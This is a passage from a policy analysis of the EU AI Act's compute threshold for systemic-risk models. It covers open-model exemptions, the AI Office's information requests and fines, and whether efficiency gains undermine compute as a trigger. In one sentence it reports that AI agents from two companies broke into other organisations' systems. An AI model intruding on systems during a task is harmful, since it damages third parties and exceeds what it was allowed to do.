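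The criteria on reach suit online services better than open models. A company that sells access has a list of its business customers, and having 10,000 of them in the EU creates a presumption. A firm that downloads V4-Pro and runs it on its own servers doesn't have to register with DeepSeek, so even DeepSeek may not know how many firms do this. A widely used open model could therefore stay below 10,000 registered business users indefinitely.

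Article 52 also expressly allows the Commission to designate a model if it becomes aware that the model presents systemic risks and the provider hasn't notified it. The standard of comparison is likely to be the hard part, because a model can be trained with 10^25 FLOP and still be well behind the leading models in capability. The Commission would then have a weak case for designation, even though the compute presumption might apply.

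A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but no earlier than six months after the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that withheld its token count until after the designation might fail this test because the count already existed, which gives providers a reason to answer the first letter.

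The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A claim that the Commission has designated a particular model needs support from that list or from the decision itself.

### Open models and the missing paperwork

The technical documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office is the document most likely to settle a dispute over compute. It covers the model's architecture, training process, computational resources and energy consumption. But according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider doesn't have to draw it up for a model released under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information on its architecture and usage made public, unless the model has systemic risk.

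The Commission would use the documentation to find out whether the model crossed the threshold, but the provider has to supply it only if the model did. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but neither has to state the training compute.

The same exemption means the provider of an open model doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 54, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a company outside the EU must normally do so before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

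This circularity doesn't protect every provider. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max as a closed service, so it must provide the documentation and appoint a representative whatever the model's compute. Quinn Emanuel concludes that a licence loses the open-source exemption if it restricts distribution or requires payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. The problem is greatest when a developer's licence qualifies, as DeepSeek's may, and its model is close to the threshold.

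Article 91 solves most of this problem on paper. The Commission can request "additional information" as well as existing documents to assess compliance with any part of the Act, including the duty to notify, which has no open-source exemption. The Commission can't tell whether a provider has complied with that duty without knowing the compute, so it seems to have the power to ask about tokens and chip-hours. Exempt providers also have a duty to cooperate with the Commission.

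The Commission can probably use Article 91 to find out whether a provider has a duty to notify, since the duty would otherwise be unenforceable against anyone who ignored it. A provider could object that the article is only for checking compliance with duties already established. An alert from the scientific panel would weaken that objection, because Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers to assess whether a model belongs in the class. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

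Article 91 can't create records or guarantee that they are true. An exempt provider may never have calculated its total by the Commission's rules, although a company that ran thousands of chips for months will surely have logs. The provider could also send false token and chip-hour figures that agree with each other. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests for information and access to models, but not searches of a provider's offices or data centres.

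If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can designate the model on the evidence it has. Designation ends the exemption and makes the documentation and the representative compulsory.

### The first requests

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it still regards as its first tool. It first used its formal powers on 24 August, when it sent providers requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria and appointed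 a representative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the EU's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU asked some developers of the most advanced models about protecting models from theft, giving access to outside evaluators and monitoring how people use the models. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. She did not list training compute among the subjects of the questions.

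Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia, so it is unclear whether any was Chinese. Citing Euronews, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) later named two of them. It reported that the AI Office had written to both companies about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Both companies were already talking to the AI Office, so their cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a provider that doesn't reply.

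According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine for not responding only after that. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a smaller lab could face at most €15 million. The same maximum applies to giving false answers, refusing access for an evaluation and breaking the Act's other rules, including the duty to notify.

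Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can order interim measures sooner, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An unanswered letter about compute is unlikely to meet these conditions by itself. When Virkkunen spoke about enforcement in mid-October, she was still describing requests for information rather than fines.

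Staffing may limit how many such cases the AI Office can pursue. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each company that received a letter in August. The scientific panel adds expertise, but it had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, according to 1848's copy of the press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A dispute over a few per cent of one model's compute would have to compete for staff time with incidents in which agents attacked real companies.

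### Companies and copies out of reach

The Act binds Chinese and European providers equally, but a fine is harder to collect from a Chinese provider if it has no subsidiary, property or bank account in the EU. The Commission would have nothing there to seize and would need help from Chinese authorities. Its main leverage is control over access to the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

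That threat matters more to a company with more business in Europe. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its product-management software, so Alibaba has European customers to lose. A lab that earns little in Europe and releases its weights for free has much less reason to answer.

Huxiu also describes pressure from the Chinese side. Companies that embrace the EU's rules to expand there might trigger Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of frontier models abroad. It notes that no Chinese model developer signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined. That code has nothing to do with compute, so the absence is at most a hint about how these companies would respond to a letter. (The commentary's claim that models with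 70 billion parameters or more automatically carry systemic-risk duties is wrong. The Act has no such rule.)

Even a provider that cooperates fully can't completely withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. It can take the model off public repositories and close its own service in the EU, but the downloaded copies keep working, and anyone who has one can post it again. Huxiu gives the example of Floxy, an Estonian company that cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. If such a company runs the model on its own machines, an order addressed to DeepSeek wouldn't stop the model from running.

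## Whether efficiency gains make compute a poor trigger

The AI Office can question the right companies only if the compute threshold identifies the right models. Critics say the threshold becomes less reliable every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

### The objection in numbers

Suppose the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls g-fold a year. If a model took 10^25 FLOP, an equally capable one trained t years later takes

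10^25 ÷ g^t FLOP

and its developer stays below a threshold that hasn't moved. The EU's figure dates from 2023, as Bertuzzi notes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). At g = 3, what took 10^25 FLOP then takes 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that g is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He calls this a personal guess that could easily change. Other researchers' estimates range even more widely. Gundlach gets 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when he holds data and model size fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about 60 for developers matching a level that someone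 else has already reached.

| Yearly gain (g) | Origin of the figure | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, for pre-training only | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10^22 |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 8 × 10^19 |
| 60 | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even the lowest rate gives a figure well under the threshold, so the objection doesn't depend on which estimate is right. But the highest rates can't have held for three years. At g = 50, matching the leading models of 2023 would take a hundredth of the compute used to train ImageGPT, the small image model in Epoch AI's worked example.

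Ho also has doubts about his own central figure, a tenfold yearly gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold improvement between two fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. If so, some of the saving is compute that another developer spent and nobody counted.

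He also suspects that some improvements save more in larger runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a developer using 10^22 FLOP benefits less than the formula assumes. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation.

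The price of running a model is a separate measure from the compute used to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and sellers competed. Without those effects, the estimate is about threefold a year. Training compute can rise while the price of running models falls, because a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run can train a small one on far more text, which raises the training compute for a model of that size.

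How much the objection matters depends on what the threshold is for. The Commission lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which suggests that the heaviest duties are meant for models near the frontier. A model that only matches the leaders of 2023 is no longer near it. But some dangers, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, don't shrink when other models improve. If the threshold is meant to guard against those, a fixed one misses more and more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

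DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a model near the frontier with compute below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP with a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 approached on some benchmarks within months. Repeating this against the largest training runs would be much harder. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a rival that stayed under 10^25 would have to be 46 times as efficient to match it.

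### Reasoning, distillation and tools

In 2025, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argued that the EU couldn't solve the problem by periodically lowering the threshold, which would be enough only if better pre-training were the sole change. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. Since then, developers have found other sources of capability that a single compute total describes badly.

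One efficiency gain comes from reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1-high scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and using the same compute for more pre-training would probably have changed the scores very little.

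The comparison relies on guesses because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or disclosed how much compute the extra training took. Also, o1-high does more computation for each answer, so part of its lead comes from running the model rather than from training it.

The evidence from DeepSeek's R1-Zero is firmer because its base model is public. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The writers estimate that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek's GPU-hours imply a lower figure, which strengthens their case.

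Reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training. In 2025 the compute spent on it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. A developer's newest flagship can therefore have a lower total than the one before it. The EU counts reinforcement learning, so as this stage grows, its total misses less than one that excludes it. But the EU gives a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same weight as a FLOP of pre-training, even if the reinforcement learning adds much more capability.

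Developers also spend compute outside the training run that regulators count. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The EU total omits the compute used to train the teacher and any reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The same complaint has been made about this compute, but the EU rules already largely address it.

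The effect can be large on a single test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 49.1% on GPQA, about the same as GPT-4o. The small model's pre-training took around 8 × 10^23 FLOP, judging by Epoch AI's figure for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly fifty times as much.

That ratio overstates how much compute distillation saves, because the small model reasons at length and GPT-4o doesn't, and because small distilled models tend to do worse on questions that need broad knowledge. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce compute several-fold across many tasks but doubts that the reduction can reach tenfold. With a fivefold reduction, a model just under the EU threshold could match one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

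Tools added after training also make models more capable, with no extra training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much stronger programmer by letting it run code and use other software. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability which takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. A compute total fixed at the end of training cannot reflect what users add later, though a pre-release test of the model without those additions would miss it too.

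*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of risk, and asks the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft, which both build models, supported the project, but the argument about distillation and small specialised models does not depend on their support.

### Too many models as well as too few

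Other critics argue that the threshold catches too many models. Epoch AI's list of 33 models, which leaves out fine-tuned versions of the same base model, includes Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25, and Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25. Hardly anyone would now call either a frontier model.

The number of models above compute thresholds will grow quickly. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranges from about 10 to 80, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the frontier.

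Both complaints can be true at once, but no single threshold can resolve both. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest runs grows about 4.6-fold a year. To stay as far behind those runs as it was in 2023, the threshold would have to rise to 10^25 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^26. To keep catching models of the same capability at g = 3, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,600.

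### Where the EU's review stands

The Commission accepted both points in 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, but sets no date.

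The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the Act. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported a revision combined with a way for providers to rebut the resulting classification.

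Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the level California and New York use, would help the French developer Mistral, whose Large 2 model used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The presumption of systemic risk would also no longer cover the four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or, on outside estimates, Qwen3-Max. The dispute over V4-Pro's last 3% would no longer matter, and the AI Office would have to designate any of these models it still considered risky.

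Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews and a threshold that adjusts as technology changes. If the EU tied the threshold to the largest training runs, it would need to know how large those runs are, and some developers outside China also keep this secret. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision and gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

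Progress since then has been slow. LexisNexis reported that the internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 also listed the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised". That is hard to reconcile with Regnier's promise of benchmarks. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. As of early December, there is no public sign of a new figure.

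### The defence, and a developer who won't answer

The researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI don't want to abolish compute thresholds. Developers allocate compute before training begins, so they know early whether their duties will apply. Auditors can check the total afterwards, and a FLOP is the same unit at every company. The most capable models still tend to come from the largest runs. A threshold also doesn't have to measure danger precisely if it is used to choose which models to examine more closely.

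Secrecy weakens some of these advantages more than others. Advance knowledge is lost first, because only the developer has it. If a company abroad doesn't notify the Commission, the AI Office may first hear of the model when the public does, and by then it's also possible to test the model's capabilities.

An audit needs logs that only the developer has. The AI Office can demand them but has no evident power to collect them itself.

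Compute estimates for different models are hard to compare even though they share a unit, because one may come from a token count and another from test scores, with very different errors. Efficiency gains make estimates based on test scores less accurate. Epoch AI declined to use this method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than those on the reference curve, so the method would have overestimated its compute. If g is 10, a curve fitted to models one year older overstates compute about tenfold.

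The efficiency objection is weakest when compute is used to select models for scrutiny, since even a rough estimate can justify a letter asking for information, and a wrong guess gives an honest developer only some extra paperwork. But this selection still misses the models the objection is about, because their true compute is low and disclosure would not change that.

### Other triggers

Critics have proposed replacing or supplementing compute with company size, number of users or model capability. Each criterion would require different information from a developer that doesn't reply.

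| Trigger | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open weights) | Qwen3.7-Max (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Close estimate, if the published token count is true | Inference from Alibaba's earlier models |
| Company revenue or research spending | Little to go on, as DeepSeek is privately held | Public accounts for Alibaba as a whole |
| Number of users | Rough signs for the app, almost none for downloaded copies | Alibaba holds the customer list |
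| Capability tests | The AI Office can download the model and test it | The AI Office can test it through the public service, if it can get an account |

Rules that apply to whole companies would avoid arguments over which FLOP to count. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) discusses them as one possible answer to distillation and reinforcement learning. They work well for firms that publish accounts, as MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed their shares, but badly for private labs. A revenue test could also exempt a lab that gives its best models away. Research spending would be a better measure of such a lab, but outsiders would have to estimate it from chips and salaries, with errors at least as large as those for compute.

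User numbers are already among the criteria for designation, and one of six studies published by the Commission's research centre in October 2025 dealt with a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). A large user base means a fault can do widespread harm. But the number of users is a poor guide to what one malicious user could do with a capable model that few people have noticed.

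Capability tests depend least on the developer's cooperation, particularly for open models. They also address the efficiency objection, because a model that reached a dangerous level with little compute scores the same as one that needed far more. Testers can also give the model tools, and the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model.

The main drawback of capability tests is that a regulator without the developer's help can run them only after a model's release, when it may be too late to recall copies of an open model. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, so the AI Office would need private tests, and it would have to decide which results count as high-impact. Its evaluation team is too small to test every model, so it would still need a quick way to choose which ones to test. It can use rough compute estimates for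 this, provided it also tests models whose public scores look too high for their estimated compute.
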